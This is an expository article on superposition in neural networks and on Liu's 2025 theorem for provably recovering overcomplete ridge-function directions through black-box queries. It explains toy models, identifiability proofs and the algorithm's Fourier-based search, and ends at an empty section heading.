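# What provable black-box feature recovery shows about superposition in real neural networks

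## Superposition in activations, and functions known only through queries

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network stores more properties of its input than it has numbers to store them in. It would explain why trained networks are so hard to read for interpretability researchers, who try to work out what these networks compute and how. A December 2025 theorem from computational learning theory seems relevant to this problem. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) proves that an algorithm can find the hidden directions in a certain kind of function by choosing inputs and reading outputs, even when there are more directions than dimensions. Whether the theorem applies to the properties that real networks store depends a lot on what "feature" means in each case.

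### Features as directions

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. This vector is the layer's *activation* for that input. The number of entries in the vector is its dimension, d, which is in the thousands for a large language model.

A network would be easy to interpret if each entry of the activation, called a *neuron*, tracked one recognisable thing. Some neurons do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which gave the hypothesis its standard form, describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves and to little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

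So researchers look for directions instead of single entries. The old example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems use to represent words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". Some direction in that space seems to track gender, although no single entry does. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the general claim, known as the linear representation hypothesis, as a formula. With h for the activation, it reads

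h ≈ ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + … + ρₙwₙ.

Each ρⱼ measures how strongly the input has some property, such as "is written in French" or "contains a dog", and each wⱼ is the direction in the activation along which the network stores that value. An *activation feature* is a property stored this way. Finding the feature values may take a lot of nonlinear computation. Only the final step, from those values to the activation, has to be linear.

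Elhage and colleagues loosely define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. They considered letting any function of the input be a feature, but that seems too broad, since "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. Counting only properties that humans understand seems too strict, since a model that predicts protein structures might pick up some chemical regularity that nobody has named yet. Because the definition is loose, nobody has an independent list of a real language model's true features against which to check a method's answers.

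### How sparsity makes room

An activation space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A network with d features or fewer can give each feature its own perpendicular direction, and the inner product of the activation with wⱼ then recovers ρⱼ with nothing else mixed in. *Superposition* means storing more than d features, so that some of their directions must overlap. This causes *interference*, in which a readout along one direction also picks up a share of every other active feature whose direction overlaps it.

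The number of directions in d-dimensional space that are almost perpendicular to one another, within some fixed tolerance, can grow exponentially with d, so a network can represent many features with little overlap between any two. These small overlaps still add up if hundreds of features are active at once, but this rarely happens when features are *sparse*, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head.

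The smallest possible case of superposition has two features sharing a single dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores the difference between the features, h = ρ₁ − ρ₂, so their directions are +1 and −1. A decoder then applies the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, to estimate the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both estimates are correct unless both features are active, in which case the features cancel and both estimates are zero. The expected squared error, summed over the two features, is therefore 2p². If the network instead stored the first feature perfectly and always guessed zero for the second, the error would be p. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with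 sharing and 0.05 without it, but sharing gives the larger error when p is above 1/2.

Shi and colleagues calculate that without the ReLU, the best linear decoder accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features become.

No decoder can tell two inputs apart if they produce the same activation. For example, if three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and all three features are equally active, the directions sum to zero and the activation is identical to that of an input with no features. Superposition works only if such combinations are rare.

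Polysemantic neurons prompted the superposition hypothesis, but they are weak evidence for it. Suppose a network stores two features along perpendicular directions in the plane of two neurons, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. Superposition is a claim about the number of feature directions and the angles between them, and the neurons are one choice of axes for describing those directions.

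### The five-feature toy model

In 2022 it was still unclear whether neural networks ever develop superposition through training alone. Nobody knew the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues invented some and trained a very small network to store them.

The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into d numbers and then tries to restore it:

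h = Wx, followed by x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a d × n weight matrix, and h is the activation. The column Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i, because Wx equals x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ. This is a sum of directions weighted by feature values, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. The second step takes the inner product of h with each column, adds a constant bᵢ (the *bias*) for each feature, and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error between x and x′, weighting each feature's squared error by its importance Iᵢ.

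With n = 5 and d = 2, when the features are dense and differ in importance, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions and drops the fifth. At 90% it stores all five in a pentagon. If the features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, the pentagon is regular, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. Training by gradient descent has trouble moving from one geometry to another, so the researchers fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest error.

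Five directions in a plane are tolerable when features are rarely active together, because the ReLU and bias limit the interference from a single active feature. If the active feature is two places round the pentagon from an absent one, at 144 degrees, it contributes a negative number to the absent feature's readout, which the ReLU sets to zero. If it is a neighbour, at 72 degrees, it contributes a positive number, which a slightly negative bias reduces, and training adjusts the lengths of the columns to compensate. If the five features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, no feature is active on about 77% of inputs, exactly one on about 20%, and two or more on just over 2%. The network does badly on that small fraction of inputs with several active features, but it keeps three features that it would otherwise lose.

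In the linear version of the model, which has no ReLU, every overlap adds to the error, whether its sign is positive or negative. Elhage and colleagues find that storing more than d features in this version never reduces the total error.

The toy model has since become a standard test case. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to check a method for splitting a network's weights into parts, because the right answer is known in advance. It is less clear how much of the toy model carries over to large networks. Its creators expected superposition itself to generalise but were much less sure about the polygons, which they thought might be partly a quirk of the set-up. Their caution looks justified, because the tidy polygons depend on features being independent, and words in real text are not. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network to store which of 10,000 words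 occur in passages of Wikipedia text, and found that words which occur together can have overlapping directions that help reconstruct one another. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and the months are arranged in a circle.

### Finding the directions afterwards

The feature directions of the toy model can be read off the columns of W. A researcher studying a trained language model can record as many activations as they like, but each one is a weighted sum of feature directions, and neither the directions nor their number is known beforehand. Elhage and colleagues described finding them as a sparse coding problem, which means looking for a set of directions such that every activation is a combination of only a few. They expected the problem to be enormous for a large model, roughly like factorising a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of words.

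Researchers usually look for activation features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. They then treat the learned directions as candidate features.

It is hard to know whether the candidates are right, because a set of directions can rebuild the activations well without being the set that the network uses. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A proof that some algorithm returns the true directions, and only those, would therefore be useful.

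### Learning a function from queries

Computational learning theory deals in proofs of that kind. It asks when an algorithm can reconstruct an unknown function from limited information, and how much computation this takes. The functions in Liu's theorem are built out of *ridge functions*. A ridge function has the form

f(x) = s(v·x),

where x is a vector with d entries, v is a fixed vector of length one, and s is a function of a single number. The inner product v·x measures how far x extends in the direction v, and nothing else about x affects the output. In two dimensions the graph looks like a sheet of corrugated iron: the height changes along v and stays constant across it. The vector v is the *response direction* and s is the *response function*.

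A *sum of ridge functions* adds several of these together:

f(x) = s₁(v₁·x) + s₂(v₂·x) + … + sₙ(vₙ·x).

The response functions can all be different. If they are all ReLUs, apart from a constant multiplier on each, the sum is a small neural network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron takes an inner product with the input and the output adds up the results. (The letter x has changed its job. In the toy model it was the list of n feature values, and here it is a point in a space of d dimensions.)

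An algorithm has *query access* to f if it can choose any vector x and read off the output. It can't see the directions, the response functions or the number of terms. Liu also allows each output to be off by at most some small ε. Learning theory more commonly uses a passive set-up, in which the algorithm receives outputs at points drawn from some probability distribution instead of choosing the points itself. Liu prefers queries partly because a researcher can feed a trained model carefully chosen inputs, and partly because queries remove the need to assume a realistic distribution for the data, which is hard to write down.

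The *query space* is the vector space from which the algorithm chooses its points. It could be the space of a network's inputs or the space of activations at one layer. In the second case, f is the function that the rest of the network computes from those activations. The theorem doesn't specify which space to use, and Liu requires only that it be known.

A collection of directions is *overcomplete* if it contains more directions than the space has dimensions (n > d). The directions are *identifiable* if the available observations determine them uniquely, up to ambiguities stated in advance. Sign is one such ambiguity here, because replacing v with −v and reversing the sign of the response function's input leaves the ridge function unchanged, so no number of queries could distinguish the two. Two further quantities affect how hard a function is to recover. The *separation* γ is the smallest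 sine of the angle between any two response directions, and it is close to zero when two of them nearly lie on the same line. The *Lipschitz constant* L bounds how much a function can change per unit of change in its input. A response function with a large L can rise and fall sharply between two nearby queries without the values at those queries revealing it.

### Liu's question

Liu uses these definitions to frame superposition as a problem about queries. Given query access to a function that is a sum of ridge functions, or close to one, "can we learn the underlying features?" Liu also asks whether this becomes harder, or impossible, when the directions are overcomplete.

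The question joins two literatures that define "feature" differently. Liu's paper titles its definition of a ridge function "Ridge Function (Feature)", so a feature there is one way in which a function's output responds to the point queried. For Elhage and colleagues, a feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, and its direction is the one along which the network adds that property's value to an activation. Both papers use the term "superposition" when there are more directions than dimensions, but the directions in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon describe what goes into an activation, while Liu's describe how an output depends on a vector supplied from outside.

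## Why nonlinear responses make the directions identifiable

According to Liu, an algorithm can learn the response directions of a sum of ridge functions, even an overcomplete one, as long as the response functions are not too close to straight lines. An older result with a short proof explains why straight lines are the only obstacle. The proof relies on a condition about how the function behaves very far from the origin. Without that condition, the result is false even for a quadratic.

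### The theorem and its corollary

The unknown function f is a sum of n ridge functions in d dimensions, with response functions s₁, …, sₙ and directions v₁, …, vₙ. Liu assumes that every response function satisfies sᵢ(0) = 0 and is L-Lipschitz, so its slope is never steeper than L. The directions must be separated by at least γ. The output at every point can be wrong by as much as ε, and an adversary could choose the errors within that limit.

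The user chooses a radius R, a target accuracy ε′ and an allowed failure probability δ. Under Theorem 2.7, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs a new sum of ridge functions that is within ε′ of f at every point x of length at most R. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, n, L, R, 1/γ, 1/ε′ and log(1/δ). The query error ε must be smaller than the reciprocal of another polynomial in these quantities. Liu does not specify the exponents.

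Corollary 2.8 is about finding the directions of f, which is a separate problem from matching f inside a ball. In the same setting, the algorithm can return a list of at most n directions. Each lies within ε′ of some true vᵢ or of −vᵢ, so none is spurious. The list can omit vᵢ only if some straight line az + b stays within ε′ of sᵢ(z) for all z between −R and R. A sparse autoencoder provides neither guarantee for its candidate directions.

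Whether a response counts as nearly linear depends on R and ε′. For example, a neuron with response ReLU(z − b) has an output that starts to rise at the threshold b. If R = 10 and b = 0, the best-fitting line is off by 2.5 at its worst points, so the algorithm has to return the direction at any reasonable accuracy. If b = 9.9 instead, the output is zero over almost the whole interval and the best line is off by only 0.05, so with ε′ = 0.1 the algorithm may leave this direction out. With a larger R, the algorithm would recover this direction but use more queries.

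The corollary also implies that small errors in the outputs cannot hide a completely different set of nonlinear directions. Suppose two different sums of ridge functions both satisfy the assumptions and lie within ε of the outputs. With high probability, the same list is correct for both, so every clearly nonlinear direction of one sum is close to something on the list, and everything on the list is close to some direction of the other sum. The two sums therefore have almost the same nonlinear directions.

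### What the assumptions exclude

The condition sᵢ(0) = 0 is a normalization. Without it, we could add a constant to one response function and subtract it from another without changing f. To satisfy the condition, we can query f at the origin and subtract that value from f.

The separation γ rules out near-duplicate directions whose contributions cancel. Suppose v and w are a thousandth of a radian apart, and f contains s(v·x) − s(w·x) with L = 1. The projections v·x and w·x differ by at most a thousandth of the length of x, so within a ball of radius 10 the pair contributes at most 0.01 to the output. A query error of that size hides both directions, however curved s is. Liu notes that separation may not be necessary for recovering the function alone, which makes sense because a pair that cancels contributes almost nothing to the output.

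Because the sine of 180 degrees is zero, v and −v cannot appear as separate directions. Merging them loses no generality, since s(v·x) + t(−v·x) depends only on v·x and is therefore a single ridge function. But the merged response can look very different from its parts. For example, ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) is |z|. If the second term is subtracted instead, the result is z, so two nonlinear neurons merge into a linear response and the algorithm may return no direction for them. Neurons that share a direction but have different thresholds also merge in this way.

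Separation allows more than d directions. The pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy model has five directions in a plane. As lines through the origin, neighboring directions are 36 degrees apart, so γ is about 0.59. A hundred evenly spaced lines in a plane still have a γ of about 0.03.

The Lipschitz condition limits the slope of a response function, which prevents it from spiking undetected between two queries. Limiting the slope wherever the reconstruction has to be accurate would be enough for this, but the theorem's assumption limits it along the whole real line.

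This result does not require some conditions that other recovery theorems impose. The directions need not be *generic*, which usually means that any d of them are linearly independent. All n directions could lie in one plane of a thousand-dimensional space. The response functions need not be differentiable, so ReLU and |z| both qualify, and the functions need not resemble one another. Liu's lemma on finding directions assumes at least three dimensions, but it also covers functions of two variables, because each can be treated as a function of three variables that ignores the third.

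### Why two descriptions must share their directions

Suppose someone knew the output of f at every point, with no error at all. If even that left the directions undetermined, no algorithm could find them. So consider two descriptions of the same f, each a sum of at most n ridge functions, and subtract one from the other. Terms that lie along the same line merge, which leaves

g₁(u₁·x) + g₂(u₂·x) + … + gₘ(uₘ·x) = 0 for every x,

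where no two of the directions u₁, …, uₘ are parallel and m is at most 2n. If a direction occurs in only one description, its g is the response function from that description, possibly with the sign reversed. If it occurs in both, its g is the difference between the two responses. The descriptions can disagree only to the extent that the g's can be something other than zero.

Buhmann and Pinkus (1999), in *Identifying Linear Combinations of Ridge Functions*, proved that if the g's are continuous, each must be a polynomial of degree at most m − 2. They refer to Diaconis and Shahshahani for smooth functions, where the proof uses derivatives. Pinkus (2012), in *Smoothness and uniqueness in ridge function representation*, proved a closely related result with finite differences, which make the idea easier to see.

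Start by removing the second term. Since u₁ and u₂ are not parallel, there is a vector c that is perpendicular to u₂ but not to u₁. Moving from x to x + c leaves u₂·x unchanged. Write the equation down at x + c, write it down again at x, and subtract. The second term cancels, and the first becomes

g₁(u₁·x + h) − g₁(u₁·x), where h = c·u₁ is not zero.

Every other term changes in the same way, into a ridge function along its old direction with a new response. This leaves an equation of the same form with at least one fewer term. We repeat the step with a vector perpendicular to u₃ but not to u₁, then with one for u₄, and so on. After m − 1 subtractions, only the term that came from g₁ is left, and it equals zero.

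Removing u₂, …, uₘ one at a time requires only that no two directions be parallel, so the proof holds no matter how far n exceeds d. Using a single vector perpendicular to all of them would be quicker, but in the overcomplete case there is usually no such vector, because these directions span the space.

The remaining equation involves only g₁, a function of one variable. Rescaling c changes h, so the equation holds for every step size. If m = 2, it reads g₁(z + h) − g₁(z) = 0 for all z and h, so g₁ is constant. If m = 3, the difference g₁(z + h) − g₁(z) is the same at every z, so g₁ is a straight line. If m = 4, g₁ can be a quadratic, and each further term allows one more degree. For a smooth g₁, dividing each difference by its step and letting the steps shrink shows that the derivative of order m − 1 is zero, so g₁ is a polynomial of degree at most m − 2. If g₁ is continuous but not smooth,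 like the ReLU, Buhmann and Pinkus first average it over a short window. The averaged function is smooth and still satisfies the equation, so it is a polynomial of degree at most m − 2. So is its limit as the window shrinks, which is g₁ itself. The same argument works for every other g.

The proof needs some regularity. In 1905 Hamel showed that the equation g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y) has discontinuous solutions as well as linear ones. The discontinuous solutions also make g(x₁) + g(x₂) − g(x₁ + x₂) zero everywhere, although they are not polynomials. Continuity excludes them, and every Lipschitz function is continuous.

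The Lipschitz condition bounds the slope of each g by 2L everywhere, because each g is either L-Lipschitz or the difference of two L-Lipschitz functions. A polynomial of degree two or more gets steeper without limit, so every g must be a straight line. It passes through the origin because all the response functions are zero there.

So a direction that appears in only one of the two descriptions has a linear response, which means every direction with a nonlinear response appears in both. For example, the term ReLU(v·x) puts a crease in the graph of f along the set of points where v·x = 0, and v is perpendicular to that crease. Terms along other directions have creases at other angles, so they cannot smooth this one out. Pinkus proves more generally that if a sum of ridge functions has k continuous derivatives, then so does each of its response functions, provided Hamel's pathological functions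 are excluded.

Uniqueness under a Lipschitz condition was therefore a short step from what mathematicians knew in 1999. Buhmann and Pinkus also gave a method for finding unknown directions. The gradient of a single term s(v·x) points along v, but with n terms the gradient mixes all the directions, and they separate them using derivatives of order 2n − 1 at the origin. Lower orders are not always enough, since two different descriptions with n terms each can differ by polynomials of degree up to 2n − 2. The method requires each response function to have 2n − 1 continuous derivatives near zero, with the last one nonzero at zero, which rules out the ReLU. For a function with a thousand terms, it needs derivatives of order 1,999, which would be hopeless to estimate from outputs that contain any error. Buhmann and Pinkus call their method "rather more theoretical than practical". Liu adds an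 algorithm that tolerates errors and needs only polynomially many queries.

### Linear responses

The exemption for linear responses is unavoidable. The function x₁ + x₂ is a sum of two linear responses along the coordinate axes, but it is also a single linear response, √2·z, where z is the input's coordinate along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. More generally, any sum of linear responses equals w·x for a single vector w. Queries can determine w, but not how many responses were added to produce it. An algorithm can still recover the overall function, because it can learn w without splitting it up.

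Linear pieces cause a further ambiguity, even when every response is nonlinear. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They sum to zero, so adding z to each of the three response functions leaves f unchanged. Since |z| + z = 2ReLU(z), it follows that

|v₁·x| + |v₂·x| + |v₃·x| = 2ReLU(v₁·x) + 2ReLU(v₂·x) + 2ReLU(v₃·x)

for every x. On the left, each term responds equally to positive and negative projections. On the right, each term ignores negative projections altogether. No query can tell these apart, although the three directions are the same on both sides and are fully identifiable.

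This exchange is possible only because the three directions are linearly dependent, as overcomplete directions always are. It means that identifying the directions does not necessarily determine the shapes of the responses. Liu's introduction lists the individual response functions among what the algorithm reconstructs. That is right for the paper's first theorem, which assumes that the responses stay between −1 and 1 everywhere, because a leftover linear piece would eventually exceed those limits. The general theorem formally guarantees recovery of only the directions and the sum of the responses.

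### Quadratic responses

Expanding the squares confirms that

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)².

In the plane, the squared distance from the origin is a sum of two ridge functions along the coordinate axes, each with the response z². It is also a sum of two ridge functions along the diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with the same response. Because the squared distance is the same in every direction, any other perpendicular pair would work too. Three lines 60 degrees apart with the response ⅔z², or the five directions of the pentagon with ⅖z², also give the same function, so the outputs don't determine the directions or how many there are.

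This doesn't contradict the uniqueness proof. Subtracting one side from the other gives four directions, so m = 4, and the proof allows polynomials of degree m − 2 = 2. Pinkus shows that for every m, some set of directions reaches this maximum degree. If m directions lie in one plane, the powers (uᵢ·x)ᵐ⁻² all belong to a space of polynomials with only m − 1 dimensions, so some combination of them cancels. *A representation problem for smooth sums of ridge functions* (2020) also notes the known result that any polynomial of degree k − 1 in two variables splits into ridge polynomials along any k given directions, provided that no two are parallel. For example, any quartic in two variables splits along any five such directions.

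Two descriptions of the same function can differ less when their directions are spread through a larger space. Pinkus observes that if any d of the directions are linearly independent, a single vector can remove d − 1 terms at once. For two descriptions of 5,000 terms each in 1,000 dimensions, with no direction in common, this lowers the maximum degree from 9,998 to 10. Quadratic responses therefore remain ambiguous. Any sum of them equals x·Mx for some symmetric matrix M, and every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. A sum of a million quadratic responses in 1,000 dimensions therefore has an exact description with at most 1,000 perpendicular directions, so nobody could tell from the outputs that the original description was overcomplete.

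The Lipschitz condition excludes z² because its slope grows forever. But a function can be quadratic over any range that someone is likely to examine and still satisfy the condition. Define

q(z) = z² when |z| ≤ R, and q(z) = 2R|z| − R² when |z| > R.

This function follows the parabola out to R and then continues in a straight line with the slope it has at R, so it is Lipschitz with L = 2R. Both q(x₁) + q(x₂) and the corresponding sum along the diagonals satisfy all of Liu's assumptions, and γ has its largest possible value, 1, because the directions in each pair are perpendicular. No point in the ball of radius R has a projection longer than R, so both sums equal the squared distance from the origin inside the ball. Outside it, they can differ. With R = 10, at (11, 0) the axis sum is 120 and the diagonal sum is 121. At (20, 0), they are 300 and about 366.

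Every straight line differs from q by at least 50 somewhere on the interval from −10 to 10, so at any accuracy finer than 50 the corollary requires the algorithm to return the axes for one function and the diagonals for the other. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two functions using only queries inside the ball, so any algorithm with this guarantee must also query outside it, even though the reconstruction only has to be accurate within radius R. Liu's algorithm samples points far beyond R, which is why the outputs have to be accurate to within ε everywhere in the space.

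If the parabola continued to a larger distance T before straightening, the Lipschitz constant would be 2T, and Liu's bound on the number of queries would grow with it. A true quadratic never straightens, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the guarantee doesn't apply.

### How much nonlinearity is enough

Liu concludes that the features in such a sum are "identifiable, even in a superposition, as long as the response functions are nonlinear". This is true under the global Lipschitz condition, but not for all nonlinear responses, and x₁² + x₂² is a counterexample. Liu's proof uses the condition to rule out such cases. The paper gives z³ as an example of a response that the search could miss, and the Lipschitz bound ensures that a response can be close to a polynomial only if it is close to a straight line.

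Without a limit on slope, the natural requirement is that the responses not be polynomials. Pinkus shows that if s is continuous and not a polynomial, then the functions s(u₁·x), …, s(uₘ·x) are linearly independent for any finite set of directions, no two of them parallel. The ReLU, the sine and most other functions used in neural networks meet this condition. The subtraction argument also holds inside a ball of radius R if every step is short enough to stay in the ball, so exact outputs there determine every direction whose response is not a polynomial between −R and R.

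Exact outputs are a demanding assumption, however, and with small errors a response that is not a polynomial can behave much like one. For example, suppose ten lines in a plane, spaced 18 degrees apart, each have the response cos z − 1. The cosine is far from linear, its slope never exceeds 1, and γ is about 0.31. Yet rotating all ten lines by 9 degrees, so that each new line falls midway between two old ones, changes the sum of the responses by at most about a billionth at any point within distance 5 of the origin.

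This follows from the power series of the cosine. When ten evenly spaced lines contribute equally, the terms in each power below z²⁰ add up to a function that is the same in every direction, so rotating the lines doesn't change it. The first power to change is z²⁰, whose coefficient is 1/20!, or roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. At distance 20 this power is no longer negligible, and the two sums differ by as much as 6.6. With n lines, the first power to change is z²ⁿ, so for a fixed radius the difference inside the ball shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. To tell the two sets of directions apart, an algorithm that stayed inside the ball would need outputs precise enough to detect this difference. The errors that Liu's theorem allows shrink only polynomially with n, so no algorithm could match its guarantee without leaving the ball, even for responses as strongly nonlinear as a cosine.

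## How the query algorithm finds the directions, and what it costs

Liu's algorithm splits f into waves. Each response direction corresponds to a line of wave frequencies, so the algorithm finds the directions by searching for these lines. To tell the lines apart, it queries f very far from the origin, and it tolerates only tiny errors in the outputs.

The main part of the algorithm assumes that every response function stays between −1 and 1. A further step extends it to unbounded functions such as ReLU.

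### Each direction becomes a line of frequencies

The *Fourier transform* writes a function as a sum of waves. For a function of one number z, the waves are cos(tz) and sin(tz), where the frequency t determines how fast they oscillate. For a function of a vector x, the waves are cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), where the frequency ω is a vector with d entries. These waves vary along the direction of ω and oscillate faster when ω is longer. The transform f̂(ω) gives the strength of the wave with frequency ω. The *Fourier mass* of a region of frequencies is the total of |f̂(ω)|² over that region.

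A ridge function s(v·x) contains only waves that vary along v. If s contains the wave cos(tz), then s(v·x) contains cos(tv·x), whose frequency vector is tv. So all the frequencies of a ridge function lie on the line through the origin in the direction v, and the frequencies of f lie on n such lines. These lines can be distinct even when n is larger than d, because any number of lines can pass through the origin in two or more dimensions.

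A ridge function is constant in the directions perpendicular to v, so its total mass is infinite. Liu therefore multiplies f by a Gaussian *window* of width ℓ, exp(−|x|²/(2ℓ²)), which equals 1 at the origin and fades towards zero far from it.

The window blurs the frequencies, for the same reason that a very short note has no definite pitch. The transform of a single windowed ridge function is

ŝ_ℓ(v·ω) · ℓᵈ⁻¹ · exp(−ℓ²r²/2),

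where ŝ_ℓ is the transform of the windowed response function and r is the distance from ω to the line. The last factor is tiny unless r is around 1/ℓ or less in each perpendicular direction. The window therefore turns the line into a tube of width about 1/ℓ, and a wider window gives a thinner tube.

All n tubes overlap at the origin. A point on one line at distance t from the origin is at least tγ from every other line, where γ is the separation, so the tubes are distinct only where t is much larger than 1/(γℓ). The search therefore has to ignore frequencies near the origin, and it can find a direction only if the response has enough mass further out.

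Liu proves that most responses have mass at frequencies where the tubes are separate. A bounded response is strong enough to matter only if its values between −R and R differ by at least Δ, the accuracy to which the algorithm must find the directions. If ℓ is at least 20(R + L)/Δ, every such response has a mass of at least Δ²/(8Rℓ²) at frequencies between Δ/(8√(Rℓ)) and 4ℓ·log(ℓR/Δ). As the window widens, the tubes shrink like 1/ℓ, faster than the lower end of this range, which shrinks like 1/√ℓ. A wide enough window therefore separates the tubes throughout the range.

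### Estimating the mass near a slice

Liu's Algorithm 1 uses products of outputs at pairs of points to estimate the mass of f̂ near a whole slice of frequency space, such as all the frequencies whose first coordinate is close to 3. The algorithm could estimate f̂ at any one frequency by averaging f(x) against a wave of that frequency, but a grid of frequencies in d dimensions has exponentially many points, too many to check one by one.

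A single wave shows why products work. Let f(x) = cos(ω·x), and multiply the outputs at the points x − u/2 and x + u/2. Averaged over x, the product is ½cos(ω·u), which depends only on the frequency and the shift u between the two points. Now let all the shifts lie along one axis, with random signed lengths z drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 2K. Multiply each product by cos(cz) for some chosen number c, and average again. The result is

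¼exp(−K(a − c)²) + ¼exp(−K(a + c)²),

where a is the coordinate of ω along that axis. This is large if a is within about 1/√K of c or −c, and practically zero otherwise. (Both signs appear because a cosine contains the frequencies ω and −ω.) The other coordinates of ω make no difference, because the shifts have no component along them. So the average measures the mass near the slice where this one coordinate equals c.

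Algorithm 1, the general procedure, fixes several coordinates at once. It draws a midpoint x from a Gaussian with variance ℓ²/2 in every coordinate, and a shift u from a Gaussian that varies only along the fixed coordinates. It queries f at x − u/2 and x + u/2, multiplies the two outputs, and multiplies the product by exp(−|u|²/(4ℓ²)) and by the complex wave exp(−ic·u), where c is now the vector of fixed coordinates. It averages the results of m repetitions and scales the average by (πℓ²)^(d/2). Drawing the midpoints at random has the same effect as the window, so the algorithm never has to compute the windowed function.

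The factor (πℓ²)^(d/2) is what the total mass would be if f were 1 or −1 everywhere. Relative to this total, the estimate is off by at most

8(ε + √(2log(8/δ)/m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The dimension does not appear in this bound, which is why the method remains polynomial in high dimensions. More samples reduce the second term but not the first, because Liu allows an adversary to choose the errors in the outputs. Independent random errors with mean zero would be much less harmful, since they would mostly average out.

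The Gaussian shape of the slices also matters. Liu points out that with a sharp-edged box or ball, the mass would no longer be an average over a probability distribution, and the sampling error would be much harder to control.

### Fixing one coordinate at a time

Algorithm 2 uses these estimates to search for the lines. It picks random perpendicular axes and describes each frequency by its coordinates along them. It then lays a fine grid over the first two coordinates, leaving out a small disc around the origin, and runs the search from every grid point.

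Each run begins with the third coordinate. The algorithm tries closely spaced values between −ℓ² and ℓ², estimates the mass near each slice, and keeps a value only if the mass is above a threshold. If no value passes, it abandons that grid point. Otherwise it fixes the third coordinate and moves on to the fourth. Once it has fixed all d coordinates, it has a point close to one of the lines. Dividing this point by its length gives a response direction.

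The work would grow exponentially with the dimension if the search kept splitting. With two surviving values at each coordinate, a thousand-dimensional search would end with about 2⁹⁹⁸ candidates. Choosing the axes at random helps prevent this. With badly chosen axes, different lines can have the same projection onto the plane of the first two coordinates. For example, the lines through (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) both project to the line through (1, 1), so a search starting from (1, 1) would find two possible values for the third coordinate.

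Liu proves that with random axes, all the shadows are separated by a usable margin with probability at least 1 − 1/(10n). A grid point away from the origin is then close to at most one shadow. This determines which line the search is following and the point's position along it, which together fix all the remaining coordinates. For example, if the line passes through (1, 2, −4), a search starting from (3, 6) can only find −12 for the third coordinate.

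The search could still split, because a tube has some width and several neighboring grid values can pass the threshold. Keeping all of them would multiply the candidates at every step, so the algorithm keeps only values that are well separated from one another. A kept value may be slightly wrong, and a narrow slice around it could miss the tube at later steps. Liu avoids this by testing each new coordinate with a narrow slice and then widening the slice in that coordinate for the rest of the search. With this change, at most one value survives at each coordinate.

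The method is closely related to the Goldreich–Levin algorithm of 1989, which finds the large Fourier coefficients of a function on bit strings. Goldreich–Levin fixes the bits of the frequency one at a time and discards any prefix with too little Fourier mass. It doesn't have to deal with near-duplicate frequencies, because each bit is either 0 or 1.

The search returns no spurious directions because a slice far from every line has almost no mass. Liu's bound on this mass falls exponentially with the square of the distance, measured in units of the slice's width. Many grid points lead to the same line, so the algorithm finally removes near-duplicates until the angle between any two remaining directions has a sine of at least γ/2. One run succeeds with probability at least 0.9, and a majority vote over repeated runs reduces the chance of failure to δ.

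### Rebuilding the response functions

To rebuild a response function, the algorithm estimates f̂ at regularly spaced points along the line it has found. Away from the origin, the other tubes contribute almost nothing, so these values describe the transform of one response. The algorithm then recovers the response by *Fourier inversion*, adding the corresponding waves back together, and undoes the window.

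The algorithm leaves out the lowest frequencies, where the tubes overlap. Waves this slow are almost constant between −R and R, so omitting them mainly shifts the response by a constant, which the condition s(0) = 0 determines.

Liu uses a narrower window for this step than for the search. A recovered direction is always slightly wrong, so points on the recovered line drift away from the true line as the frequency increases. The drift has to be small compared with the width of the tube, and a narrower window makes the tube wider. Keeping the drift small also requires the search to find the directions much more accurately than the user needs to know f, so rebuilding f is more demanding than listing its directions to the same nominal accuracy.

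A ReLU grows without limit, so the method doesn't work on it directly. But its slope is bounded, so Liu applies the method to the slope of f. Along a fixed axis e, the slope of s(v·x) is (e·v)s′(v·x), which is another ridge function with the same direction v. The algorithm can't query slopes, so it averages f over a small neighborhood to smooth out corners, then estimates the slope from the difference between the averages at two nearby points. It does this along each of the d axes and integrates the results to recover f.

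This also explains why Liu's guarantee for finding directions does not cover nearly linear responses. A straight line has a constant slope, and the Fourier transform of a constant has no mass away from the origin for the search to find.

### Distance, precision and the number of queries

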